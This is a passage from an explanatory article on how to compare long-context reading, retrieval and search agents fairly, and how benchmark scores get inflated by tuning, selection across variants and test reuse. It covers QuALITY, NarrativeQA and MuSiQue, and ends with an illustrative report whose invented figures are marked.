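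In one experiment, researchers took short problems that models usually solve and divided each into the evidence and the question. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end, and thousands of tokens of unrelated essays in between. The model had to copy out the evidence and the question word for word in one run, and solve the problem in a separate run.

With 30,000 tokens of essays added to its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy 97% of the problems from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, without error, the same rate as with no added text. But its accuracy in answering those problems fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

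Du, Tian and colleagues report drops of between 13.9% and 85% across their experiments. The largest was on a task of adding up variables, where Llama's accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. This is weaker evidence than the MMLU result because Llama's rate of perfect copying also fell, to 83%.

The essays might have distracted the models, so the researchers replaced them with blank space, but accuracy still fell. They then hid the filler from the model completely, which left only a greater distance between the evidence and the question. At 30,000 tokens, the two open models they tested lost between 7.9 and 50 points, depending on the task. In another version they put the blank space before the evidence, so that the evidence stayed next to the question, and the losses still reached 20 points. They suspect the cause lies in training, which may prepare models less well for some positions in a long input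 than for others.

Stronger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost nothing on the addition task, 1 point on MMLU and 7 points on school mathematics problems. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on the mathematics. The only large drop was Claude's on MMLU, from 82.2% to 14.6%. That score is well below what random guessing would give, so Claude had probably stopped giving answers in the expected form.

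The researchers also tried a remedy in which the model in effect does its own retrieval. It copies out the relevant evidence, then answers from a new prompt containing only that text and the question. For Mistral 7B, with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. For GPT-4o on RULER, an artificial long-text test, it raised the score by up to 4 points.

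Retrieval can therefore raise a score just by shortening the prompt, and the gain depends on how poorly the base model handles long prompts. This fits the LaRA results, where the models that were weakest on long texts gained most from retrieval. It also fits the QuALITY results, where GPT-4o did best with the full 5,800 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini did as well with DOS RAG as with the full text.

### Newer models and agents that search

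In 2026 the debate has moved on to agents that search a text themselves. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each document as a text file, with standard command-line tools such as grep, which lists every line that contains a given word or pattern. The agent searches for likely words, reads a few thousand characters around each hit and searches again. For example, to translate a sentence using a roughly million-character grammar of the Kalamang language, it looked up a word from the sentence and then read the 36 lines around one of the matches.

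They compared the agent with the model given the full input on seven benchmarks. Three use realistic documents, including LongBench v2, and four hide facts in long stretches of other text. With Opus 4.5, the agent's accuracy ranged from 0.4 points lower than with the full input to 40.0 points higher. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 1.0 to 30.9 points higher. The agent read about the same amount of text however long the documents were.

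The largest gains may be partly due to the agent having access to text that the full-input run lacked. Some of the inputs run to a million tokens or more, and Opus 4.5 has a window of 200,000, so it can't have read those in one prompt.

The reported savings of 4.4 to 233 times are also estimates, based on the assumption that providers would charge as little as a fifth of the current price for models limited to short inputs. At today's prices, the smallest savings might disappear.

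Other recent results favour the full text. On the novels in *SagaScale*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better when given the whole book than when searching it as an agent. But that agent could make only a few similarity searches, whereas Belcak and colleagues' agent could search for exact words and keep reading from any point. In *LongR* (2026), a model trained specifically to reason over long inputs beat both plain retrieval and a searching agent on LongBench v2.

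An agent's score depends on how it searches and on the program that runs it. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with embedding search on 116 questions about past conversations. Grep generally scored higher, but scores also depended strongly on which agent program ran the search and how it passed the results to the model. A paper that compares "an agent" with the full text therefore tests one particular agent, and a better one might reverse the result.

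In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) studied why ordinary retrieval fails on questions that need several facts. On a collection of 609 news articles, the top ten chunks included at least one of the needed facts for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. On MuSiQue, it is more useful to check whether retrieval finds all the needed paragraphs, since a system that finds one out of four may look successful by the usual measure.

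Even so, GPT-5 correctly answered 60% of a sample of 50 of those questions from ten chunks. It must have answered many of them without the complete evidence, as models do on MuSiQue when a gold paragraph is missing. Accuracy can therefore exceed the share of questions with complete evidence.

With the full text, GPT-5 scored 86% on the same sample, but the comparison is uneven. The retriever had to search all 609 articles, while the full-text prompt contained the right articles plus 20 others. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second test in which both methods had the same 11 research papers. The full text scored higher with all five models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. That test had only 38 answerable questions, so each lead amounts to between two and five questions, and the retrieval runs supplied only three paragraphs. In a larger run with three open models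 and 200 questions, the full text led by 0.07 to 0.24.

When the comparison included questions with no answer in the papers, the two methods looked about equal. Retrieval often missed the relevant paragraph, so the model declined to answer, which was correct for about a quarter of the questions. Some of retrieval's advantage on unanswerable questions in LaRA may have the same cause. Failing to find relevant text can raise a system's score on a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, so the test should report results for each kind separately.

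### Running a fair comparison

A fair comparison uses the same base model and answer prompt for every procedure. Each retrieval method should run at several token budgets, since a single budget can favour either retrieval or reading the whole text. On QuALITY, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens plus the full text would be enough to show how the score changes with the budget. On NarrativeQA, budgets of 5,000 to 40,000 tokens make more sense. An agent has no fixed budget, so its score should be plotted at the total number of tokens it used across all its calls.

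Retrieved chunks should be given to the model in document order, which takes no extra work. If a new system is shown to beat only retrieval that orders chunks by similarity, its gain may be no larger than DOS RAG's. When the whole text fits in the model's context window, the comparison should also include a run on the full text. When it doesn't fit, the paper should say what it removed and report results on the shorter texts separately.

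A run with only the gold evidence helps to explain the differences. It shows how well the base model does when nothing is missing and there is nothing to search through. Padding the same evidence with blank space, as Du, Tian and colleagues did, separates the effect of length from the effect of distracting text:

| Difference in score | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| DOS RAG minus plain retrieval, same chunks | Original order |
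| Full text minus DOS RAG | What selecting text loses, less what shortening it gains |
| Gold evidence minus DOS RAG | Failure to find the right passages, and distraction from the wrong ones |
| Gold evidence minus gold evidence padded to full length | Length alone |
| Padded gold evidence minus full text | Distraction by the rest of the text |

Only MuSiQue comes with gold evidence. For NarrativeQA, the plot summary is a reasonable substitute, because the question writers worked from it. QuALITY has no good substitute.

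Testing both retrieval orders at the three budgets, plus the full text, on QuALITY's 2,086 development questions takes about 41 million input tokens, or roughly $410 at GPT-6 Astra's list price. Reading every NarrativeQA test story in full, once per question, would cost about $6,000, so a random sample of stories is more practical.

The cost of preparing the documents belongs in the comparison too. Suppose a system spends p tokens on preparing a document and then t tokens on each question, and the document is L tokens long. It uses fewer tokens than full-context reading only if the number of questions about that document is greater than

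n = p / (L − t)

ReadAgent must process a text at least twice before the first question, once to divide it into pages and once to summarise them. For an average NarrativeQA story, p is at least 114,000, L is 57,000 and t is 34,000, so n is about five. NarrativeQA has about 30 questions per story, which favours ReadAgent. But someone with a single question about a new book of that length would use at least 148,000 tokens with ReadAgent, compared with 57,000 if they gave the model the whole book. DOS RAG would use about 10,000, plus a pass over the text by an embedding model small enough to run on a laptop.

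## Judging how far a score was tuned to the test

Running retrieval at six token budgets and in two orders produces twelve scores, and the highest of them will usually owe something to luck. A researcher who reports only that one makes the system look better than it would on new questions. Scores can become fitted to a test in three other ways too, and most of what happens is ordinary practice:

| What happens | When it is ordinary practice | When it is cheating or close to it |
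|---|---|---|
| Researchers choose prompts and settings on the questions they later report | They say so | They present the result as a test on unseen questions |
| They try many variants and report the best | They say how many they tried | They hide the others |
| They train a model on the benchmark's training set or a similar benchmark | They say so, since training sets exist for this | They train on the questions they report |
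| A field keeps only the methods that win on the same few tests | Always, since no single paper does it | Never |

Honest researchers can inflate a score in any of these ways, so it helps to know how large the effect can be.

### What picking the best of 20 adds

Suppose a researcher tries 20 versions of a prompt on 200 questions, and each version would get 50% right in the long run. The standard error is 3.5 points, so the 20 scores scatter around 50%. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will be about 56.6% on average. The general formula is

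expected excess = e(k) × standard error × √(1 − ρ)

Here e(k) is the average distance, in standard deviations, between the mean of a normal distribution and the highest of k random draws from it. It is 1.16 for 5 draws, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The symbol ρ is the question-by-question correlation between the variants' results.

Variants of one system tend to fail on the same questions, and luck that they all share can't lift one above the others. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, measured this for five models trained from the same small Qwen model. The correlation was 0.40 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.94 on MMLU. With those values, the formula gives these excesses, in points, for variants with a true score of 50%:

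| Variants | Questions | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.40 | Correlation of 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 200 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 200 | 8.9 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 2,086 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Trying 100 variants instead of 20 raises the excess by only about a third, while scoring them on all 2,086 of QuALITY's development questions instead of 200 cuts it by more than two thirds.

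Researchers can estimate the correlation for their own variants. If two variants both score s and disagree on a share d of the questions (one right, the other wrong), then

ρ = 1 − d / (2 × s × (1 − s))

For example, if two prompts each score 50%, and one is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the questions, their results have a correlation of 0.6. The best of 20 such prompts would score about 4.2 points too high on a 200-question test.

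The formula for the excess assumes that all the variants are equally good. If one is much better than the rest, it will usually score highest for that reason, and luck will add little to its score. The formula also assumes that the researcher chose all 20 variants before testing any of them. Someone who reads the wrong answers, rewrites the prompt and tries again can fit the test more closely than the number of attempts suggests, and Yang and Chen's statistical guarantee does not cover this kind of search.

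If a researcher tries 20 versions of a new system but runs the older one once, the whole excess is added to the new system's lead. An excess of 5 or 6 points would be nearly as large as GraphReader's 7-point lead over full-context reading on 200 MuSiQue questions. So a reader needs to know how much tuning each system got, though the similar size isn't evidence that GraphReader's lead came from tuning. If both systems got the same amount of tuning, most of the excess should cancel out.

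Small amounts of selection are common even in careful papers. Pang and colleagues reported best model scores of 55.4% on all of QuALITY and 46.7% on its HARD half, but the two scores came from different systems. The system that scored 55.4% overall scored 46.1% on the HARD half. The 0.6-point difference is harmless here, but picking the best of dozens of variants separately for each of ten tests can make a method look best on every test when no single variant is best on all of them.

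### Public and hidden questions

Benchmark makers usually guard against tuning to the test by splitting the questions. Researchers tune their systems on a development set with public answers, then report the score on a test set whose answers only the makers have. QuALITY has 2,523 training questions, 2,086 development questions and 2,128 test questions. Its makers say they will not release the test answers, so researchers have to submit their predictions to a leaderboard to get a test score.

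Pang and colleagues last updated that leaderboard in September 2024. The top entry, a version of RAPTOR with GPT-4o, scored 83.1%, and an entry from June 2023, RAPTOR with GPT-4, scored 82.6%. The difference is about 11 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

Laitenberger and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full passage and got 91.2% on the development questions, 8 points above the top of the leaderboard. The gap is probably due mostly to reading the whole passage, since RAPTOR with GPT-4o scored only about 84% to 85% on the development questions in the same study. The gap therefore doesn't show that anyone overfitted the development set. The leaderboard has no full-passage run with GPT-4o or a newer model, so it is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

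Pang and colleagues don't rank development scores alongside test scores, so they list a 66.9% result from Anthropic and Surge AI, which covers only the development set, at the bottom of the table without a rank. Many later papers, including Laitenberger's, report only development scores.

QuALITY and NarrativeQA are also part of SCROLLS, a collection of seven long-text tasks with its own leaderboard. In May 2023, the best QuALITY score there was 48.1%, from a model called CoLT5 XL. A month later, a system built on GPT-4 was entered on QuALITY's own leaderboard with 82.6%. The top score on a leaderboard therefore depends heavily on who chose to submit. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SCROLLS* still links to the SCROLLS leaderboard, but Hugging Face can't display the data because it no longer supports the kind of script that loads it.

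MuSiQue's hidden test is harder to use. Trivedi and colleagues ask researchers to upload test predictions to two leaderboards on a site run by Ai2, a research institute. A notice on Ai2's *Leaderboards* said the site would be archived in mid-May 2025, after which it would show past results but take no new submissions. Papers on new systems therefore report scores on MuSiQue's 2,417 development questions, or a few hundred of them. NarrativeQA's test answers are public, so its test set protects against tuning only if researchers chose not to tune on it.

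Even when the answers are hidden, someone can submit many variants of a system and keep the best score. The best-known case is Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies could test several unreleased variants there and retract scores. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

Yang and Chen calculate that the best of 27 related variants has to meet the same threshold as the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how alike the variants are. Outsiders usually know neither the number of variants nor their correlation, so Yang and Chen also calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stopped counting as evidence. In one of their illustrations, a lead still counts with up to 17 hidden variants, provided that every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56.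 The lowest correlation matters because one unusual variant adds another chance of a high score by luck, even if the rest are nearly identical.

### Training on a test's relatives

Training on a benchmark's own training set is legitimate, but the score then shows how well a model does after practice on that kind of question, so it isn't directly comparable with the score of a model without that practice.

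Training on a similar test can also raise a score. When DeBERTaV3-large was trained on RACE first, its score on QuALITY's test set rose from 49.0% to 55.4%. More than half of that gain may have come from getting better at picking the right option without the passage, since its closed-book score also rose by 3.6 points.

Trivedi and colleagues warn that the single-step questions behind MuSiQue's development and test sets may appear in the training sets of the five datasets they drew on, which include SQuAD and Natural Questions. MuSiQue's own splits avoid this kind of overlap, but training on all of SQuAD may expose a model to individual steps of the multi-step questions it is later tested on. They published a list of the affected questions so that others can leave them out.

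Other developers train on MuSiQue directly. For example, ReCall, a method for teaching models to use tools, has training data on Hugging Face that includes MuSiQue questions with their reference answers. A high MuSiQue score after such training is hard to interpret without scores on tests outside the training data.

Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, report such scores. Their method, CARL, trains a small model to decide when to search or run a calculation. It divides each attempt into steps and rewards a step according to how much it raised the estimated chance of a correct answer. They trained models on about 170,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and GSM8K, and kept MuSiQue and FinQA, a test about financial tables, out of the training. These are the results for a model with three billion parameters, compared with the same model using tools on instructions alone:

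| Test | Used in training? | Instructions only | CARL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | Yes | 19.4 | 44.7 | 25.3 |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 22.2 | 40.4 | 18.2 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 86.4 | 87.2 | 0.8 |
| MuSiQue | No | 4.6 | 21.1 | 16.5 |
| FinQA | No | 38.4 | 46.6 | 8.2 |

The gain on MuSiQue is almost as large as the gain on HotpotQA, so the model must have learned something that applies beyond the questions it trained on. But MuSiQue is a close relative, with multi-hop questions, short answers and the same Wikipedia search. On FinQA, which is less similar, the gain is half as large. It is still clearly positive, which is good evidence that the training taught a general skill as well as habits that suit multi-hop tests. (GSM8K left little room for improvement.)

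Kumar and colleagues report that CARL leads the best rival trained by reinforcement learning by 12.5 points on MuSiQue. By "best" they mean the highest average over three search tests. That rival scored 8.6 on MuSiQue, but another version of it scored 12.1, which reduces CARL's lead to 9.0 points. The lead is still large, but the choice of rival increased it by more than a third.

The table's scores come from samples of 500 questions per test. Kumar and colleagues also ran the main systems on all the questions, and CARL's average lead on the three search tests was 10.5 points, compared with 10.6 on the samples. This check, which few papers run, rules out a lucky sample as the explanation for the lead.

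*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even limited extra data from Chatbot Arena can improve a model's results on ArenaHard by up to 112% in relative terms. The paper treats such gains as a better fit to the Arena rather than an improvement in general quality. ArenaHard's questions come from the same source as the training data, so a gain on ArenaHard alone can't show which of the two happened.

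### When a whole field uses the same tests

Suppose 20 research groups each try an idea that doesn't help, and each idea has a 5% chance of looking like a significant gain. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. That group publishes, the others move on, and the next paper builds on that idea. A table of published methods will therefore contain some that scored well only by chance, even if every group behaved properly.

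To check how much reusing a test inflates scores, researchers have rebuilt old tests. In 2019, Recht and colleagues collected new images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that the field had used for years. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, but the models' ranking barely changed. Recht and colleagues thought the new images were slightly harder, and found little sign that years of reuse had inflated scores on the old test.

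In 2024, Zhang and colleagues did the same for GSM8K by writing over a thousand new problems, called GSM1k. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had been fitted to the old ones or trained on them. The strongest models showed little or no drop.

Work on current leaderboards is less reassuring. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much of the top score is luck on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks with results for 173 systems. They drew 5,000 random sets of about 270 tasks, ranked the systems on each, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on all 500 tasks. They then scaled the average excess down to allow for the sets' smaller size.

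The two leaders tied at 79.2%, an estimated 0.9 points too high. The record on this test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues couldn't clearly separate the top 13 systems. On 14 leaderboards, the estimated luck in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping the questions private doesn't remove this luck, because it comes from the limited number of questions.

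Yang and Chen looked at 394 pairs of models ranked next to each other on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models with downloadable weights. Only three pairs had a lead large enough to count as evidence that the higher model was better, even assuming its makers had tried only one version. One of those three leads no longer counts if the makers tried three or more versions.

These findings are compatible with the ImageNet result. Recht and colleagues compared models across a wide range of accuracy, and a few points of luck can't reorder models that are 20 points apart. But luck can reorder neighbours on a leaderboard, which are often separated by a fraction of a point. GraphReader's 20.5-point lead over BM25 retrieval on NarrativeQA would very probably hold on a new set of questions, whereas JERR's 1.5-point lead over GraphReader on MuSiQue could easily reverse.

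### Signs of tuning and what to do about it

None of these signs proves that a score is inflated, but several together are a good reason to discount a small lead:

- The paper reports development-set scores and doesn't say where the authors chose their settings.
- Chunk sizes, prompts or numbers of search steps differ from test to test without explanation.
- The authors tuned the new system but ran the older ones with default settings, or copied their scores.
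- The score comes from a few hundred questions out of thousands, and the paper doesn't say how the authors picked them.
- The gain is large on one test and absent on similar ones.

For systems that need no training, the simplest remedy is to choose all the settings using the training questions, write them down, and run the system on the development set once. QuALITY's 2,523 training questions cover 150 articles that don't appear in the development set, and researchers who only write prompts have no other use for them. MuSiQue has almost 20,000 training questions.

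Development questions that a paper did not use for tuning can serve as a fresh test. Tuning on 200 of MuSiQue's development questions leaves 2,217, far more than the 400 or so that a paired test needs to detect a 7-point gain. Writing new questions is expensive, so it is worth doing mainly when the base model may have seen the old ones in training.

A research group can also make its own hidden test by having a colleague hold back half of the development set. For QuALITY and NarrativeQA, the split should be by text, so that nobody tunes on a text that appears in the final test. Halving the number of questions makes the standard error about 40% larger, which is acceptable on QuALITY but a serious loss of precision on a sample of 200 questions.

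Researchers who have tried all their variants on the same questions can still estimate how much luck raised the winner's score, provided that they kept every variant's answers. Xu and colleagues tested their method for doing this by choosing the winner on half of a test's tasks and scoring it on the other half. The winner's original score was off by 2.38 points on average, and the corrected score by 0.73. A reader who has only the winner's score can't use the method.

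The strongest check is a test that the researchers didn't use during development, as long as it differs enough from the ones they did use. *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results among methods without training on five tests, from travel planning to MuSiQue. Success on such different tasks makes it less likely that the method suits only one of them. But the prompts could still have been adjusted to each test, and every older method kept the base model from its original paper, so part of the lead may come from the model. A stronger check would settle the prompts using four of the tests, then run the new method and the older ones once on the fifth, all with the same model.

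## Choosing tests that fit the claim and reporting the result

A system can do well on NarrativeQA by finding two paragraphs in a 60,000-token story, so a good score is weak evidence that it could summarise the whole story. Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, suggest describing long-text tasks by two properties besides length. Dispersion is how hard the necessary information is to find. It is higher when the wording is obscure, when irrelevant text separates the pieces, and when few places in the text contain them. Scope is the minimum amount of information the task requires.

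Their example is the Wikipedia article on New York City. Finding the city's population takes one easily located sentence, so scope and dispersion are both low. Counting the syllables in the article takes every word but no searching, so scope is large and dispersion is low. Working out whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy takes two passages from different places, which raises dispersion. Explaining what makes the city prominent in the world involves both large scope and high dispersion.

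| Test | Dispersion | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | Low according to Goldman and colleagues, but probably medium | Usually a few paragraphs of a book or script |
| QuALITY | Medium, because answers share few words with the text | Small for most questions |
| MuSiQue | Medium, with two to four paragraphs among 20 | Small, and often smaller than its makers intended |

Goldman and colleagues list NarrativeQA with factual tests whose answers are fairly easy to reach. That placement seems too low for questions written from plot summaries, many of which require information from several paragraphs. The researchers say their placements are subjective, and they don't offer a way to measure either property.

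Few questions in any of the three tests both require much of the text and depend on information that is hard to find. In 2024, the only tasks that needed the entire input were artificial, and the information was easy to find, as in listing a text's most common words. Tests that require only a small part of the text are still useful, since many real questions about a document need only two paragraphs, but they can't support a claim about understanding the whole document.

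### Whether a model can use a long window

To show that a model uses a long context window well, you need its scores on the same kind of question at several text lengths, because a single score on long texts also depends on how well the model answers questions about short ones. QuALITY's articles are too short for this, and cutting NarrativeQA's stories to different lengths removes some of the answers.

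Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, control the length by padding. They take a document and its question from an existing test, such as NarrativeQA or MuSiQue, add unrelated documents until the text reaches the chosen length, and shuffle the order. They leave out questions that a model can answer closed-book. Their measure, LongScore, compares the score S at length l with the average score on short texts:

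base = (S at 2,000 tokens + S at 4,000 + S at 6,000) / 3

LongScore at length l = (S at length l − base) / base

They also applied LongScore to published results on RULER, using the score at 4,000 tokens as the base. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 96.5 to 66.6 at 128,000 tokens, so its LongScore is (66.6 − 96.5) / 96.5, or −31%. Yi 34B fell from 93.3 to 77.3, which is −17%. Llama has the higher average over all lengths, 88.2 to 86.3, but Yi scores higher at 128,000 tokens.

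LongScore is useful for comparing ways of extending a model's context window, but it is a poor guide to which model to use. On the padded tests, Qwen 2.5 14B lost 31% of its short-text score and Llama 3.1 8B lost 17%, yet Qwen had the higher average on long texts, 40.7 to 36.3. The small Llama 3.2 1B averaged only 20.4 but ranked second of four by LongScore. Yang, Jin and colleagues warn that the measure is unstable for models that do badly on short texts. A story shuffled in with legal contracts also isn't much like a long book, because padding raises dispersion without raising scope.

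Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 more recent models at up to eight lengths, from 8,000 to one million tokens. They measured seven skills this way, including retrieval, multi-step reasoning and work with code. For each skill, they draw the curve of score against length and take its average height:

average height = Σ (lᵢ₊₁ − lᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁) / 2, divided by (longest length − shortest length)

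Here sᵢ is the score at length lᵢ. The overall score combines these averages with results on two tests that keep their original lengths.

When the range grew from 128,000 tokens to one million, 20 of the 26 models changed rank, seven of them by at least two places. Gemini 3.1 Pro led over the shorter range and Claude Opus 4.6 over the longer one. GPT-5.2 dropped from fourth to eighth. It still scored 98 at learning from examples in the prompt, but its retrieval score fell from 88 to 47. The overall scores have 95% intervals of about one to two points, so the larger changes in rank aren't noise.

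The longest texts count most in these averages because each length is double the one before. By the formula, the scores at 512,000 and one million tokens carry about 63% of the weight in the average over the full range. The ranking up to 128,000 tokens is more relevant for someone working with 60,000-token stories.

ATLAS has other weaknesses. If a text is too long for a model, Huang and colleagues cut out the middle, so a steep fall in the score can be due to the missing text. Their "question answering" score measures whether the model picks out the right passages, not whether it answers the question. Several parts are synthetic, and most come from public tests that later models may have seen in training. Huang and colleagues left out summarization, the most obvious task with large scope and high dispersion, because they found no reliable way to score it.

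A score averaged over a whole text can also hide failures at particular positions. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved a school mathematics problem from the end of a 64,000-token prompt to the middle, surrounded by other problems with solutions. MiMo-v2-Flash's score fell from 96% to 8%. Three of four newer models stayed within four points of their scores with the problem at the end, while the fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 32 points. When the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four newer models lost between 16 and 56 points, depending on the model and the prompt length.

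These drops probably overstate the danger for tests like QuALITY. With encyclopedia and news text around the problem, three of the five older models lost almost nothing. When the problem was in the middle position, 76% of the older models' wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem, so the models may often have solved that one instead. But in a reading test, the question usually stands apart from the document. Each figure also comes from only 50 problems.

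Reporting accuracy by the position of the evidence is still sensible, and MuSiQue makes it easy because you can put the gold evidence at the start, middle or end of the 20 paragraphs and compare the scores.

### Whether a system suits a kind of document

A claim that a system works well on contracts should be tested with questions about contracts. In the ATLAS results, models' scores on code had a rank correlation of only 0.07 with their retrieval scores, so how well a model handles one kind of long text may predict little about how well it handles another.

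LongBench v2 covers more kinds of document than the three classic tests. For *LongBench v2*, Bai, Tu and colleagues (2024) had 97 students and graduates upload documents they had read or used, from novels and financial reports to code, and write four-option questions about them. Writers had to revise a question if three language models all answered it correctly, or if an expert with search tools did so within three minutes. The final test has 503 questions on texts of 8,000 to two million words.

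Human experts scored 53.7%, but they could give up after 15 minutes, and the median text has 54,000 words. A score of 60% therefore wouldn't show that a model reads better than a person with enough time. The answers seem mostly sound. Bai and colleagues checked 70 questions and found two faulty (about 3%), but the sample is so small that the true rate could be as high as 10%.

The small number of questions is the bigger problem for claims about one kind of document. Only 30 are ordinary questions about novels, and 19 are about single legal documents. A score of 70% on 30 questions has a standard error of 8.4 points.

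Guessing also narrows the useful range of scores for weak models. *SWAA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied a faster way of processing text, in which each token can draw directly only on the tokens shortly before it. Limiting the small model Qwen3-4B to 2,000 tokens cut its score on a RULER retrieval task from 92.8% to 0. Its score on LongBench v2 fell from 35.2% to 25.8%, about what guessing gives. On LongBench v2, therefore, less than ten points separated the intact model from one that couldn't use most of the text.

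If you are choosing a system to use on your own documents, 200 questions written by people who have read those documents are probably more useful than any public test. At QuALITY's cost per question, they would cost about $1,800. A paired comparison on 200 questions can usually detect a difference of about 10 points between two systems, which is enough to rule out a much worse system but not to choose between two that perform similarly.

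### Whether a model combines distant facts

MuSiQue is weak evidence for this claim because models often answer correctly even without part of the gold evidence. Tao and colleagues built a harder test for long documents, starting from 216 LongBench v2 questions. On the original questions, 16 current models scored between 58.3% and 72.2%.

Much of that spread could be luck. If all 16 models had a true score of 65% and made independent errors, the best and worst would still differ by about 11.5 points on average. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the difference would be about 8 points.

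For the new test, Tao and colleagues scattered invented facts and competing chains, like those in their rebuilt MuSiQue questions, through long documents. The prompts have about 11,000 to 575,000 tokens. In the same four-option format, the spread among the 16 models grew to 59.2 points. They also ran the new questions three times without options. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original questions | New questions, four options | New questions, short answers |
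|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.4 | 94.4 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.1 | 75.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 64.8 | 79.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.2 | 38.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 62.5 | 35.2 | 26.4 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash came first on the original questions and twelfth on the new ones with short answers. Answer options raise scores a lot, by 27 points for Claude Opus 4.8, so the short-answer scores are the better measure. In a deletion test of three models, removing one piece of evidence made them fail 96.5% to 98.1% of the time.

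This is good evidence that a model can follow a chain of facts through a long text while ignoring similar chains. It isn't evidence that the model understood the document, because the invented facts are unrelated to the surrounding text. The facts are widely dispersed, but the model needs only a handful of sentences to answer.

*LongBench Pro* comes closer to the combination of large scope and high dispersion that Goldman and colleagues considered under-explored. It uses real documents in English and Chinese, and labels each task by whether it needs evidence from across the text, such as putting all the events in order, or from one part, such as answering a factual question from one paragraph. Leading models scored 7.3 to 10.8 points lower on tasks that need the whole text. Length mattered less for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 74.5 at 8,000 tokens and 71.8 at 256,000.

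Scope may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups contain different tasks with different scoring rules. *LongBench Pro* may also favor the five language models that drafted its questions for people to check and correct. Those five are among the top six of the 46 models tested. They may have ranked highly anyway, since they were chosen for their strength, and the checkers preferred questions that at least one of them got wrong. But it would be unwise to use the test to show that one of the five is better than a close rival.

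### Whether retrieval adds anything

Retrieval suits questions with small scope, which make up most of the three classic tests. These tests are suitable for showing that a retrieval method finds the right passages with less compute than reading everything. QuALITY takes little enough compute to run at many token budgets, NarrativeQA has documents long enough for the savings to matter, and MuSiQue comes with gold evidence.

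A broader claim, such as that retrieval can replace reading the full text, also needs to be tested on tasks with large scope. Running retrieval and full-text reading on the two groups of tasks in *LongBench Pro* would show whether retrieval falls further behind when the evidence is spread across the document. *LongHarness Bench* has large-scope tasks for agents.

Yang, Jin and colleagues point out a related problem with methods that compress every text to a fixed size. Some texts are already shorter than that, so the average score mixes compressed and uncompressed texts. The same happens with retrieval on QuALITY, where a budget of 4,000 tokens covers the shorter articles in full. Only results for articles longer than the budget show how well retrieval selects passages.

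### What developers report for their models

Developers' own tables are of little help with any of these claims. Zhang, Huang and colleagues checked the main results tables for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1 and found that none included any of seven well-known families of long-text tests, among them RULER, HELMET and LongBench. All four tables had coding and agent tests instead. DeepSeek published a LongBench v2 score of 51.5, but only for the base version of its model, in a separate table.

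The seven families don't include MRCR and GraphWalks, two long-text tests from OpenAI, so the four developers may have reported results on those. Anthropic has used GraphWalks, according to the blog Agentpedia, which quotes the company's system card from June 2026. A GraphWalks prompt is a long list of links between points, and one task is to name the points a given number of steps from a starting point. Claude Mythos 5 scored 91.1 on this task at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at one million, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.9 and 68.1.

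These results show that both models can trace links through a very long list, and that Mythos 5's score falls less as the list grows. The task doesn't involve understanding a story or article. Anyone who needs a NarrativeQA, QuALITY or MuSiQue score for a current model will probably have to run the test themselves.

### An example of a sound report

Suppose a team has built Lantern, an agent that searches an article in steps, and wants to compare it with retrieval that keeps passages in their original order. Lantern, its base model X-1, and all numbers and dates marked † are invented. The unmarked numbers describe the real QuALITY dataset or are standard statistical values.

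| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Claim | Lantern answers more questions correctly than ordered retrieval with the same token budget |
| Version | QuALITY development set, all 2,086 questions on 115 articles, with the four options |
| Base model | X-1, released 3 November 2026†, used for both systems on 24 November 2026† |
| Closed-book score | 58.0%†, or 1,210† questions, with the title and author in the prompt |
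| Scoring rule | Accuracy, with a missing or invalid letter counted as wrong (9† for Lantern, 6† for retrieval) |
| Variants tried | 12† of each system, on 300† training questions, then one run of each chosen variant at each budget |
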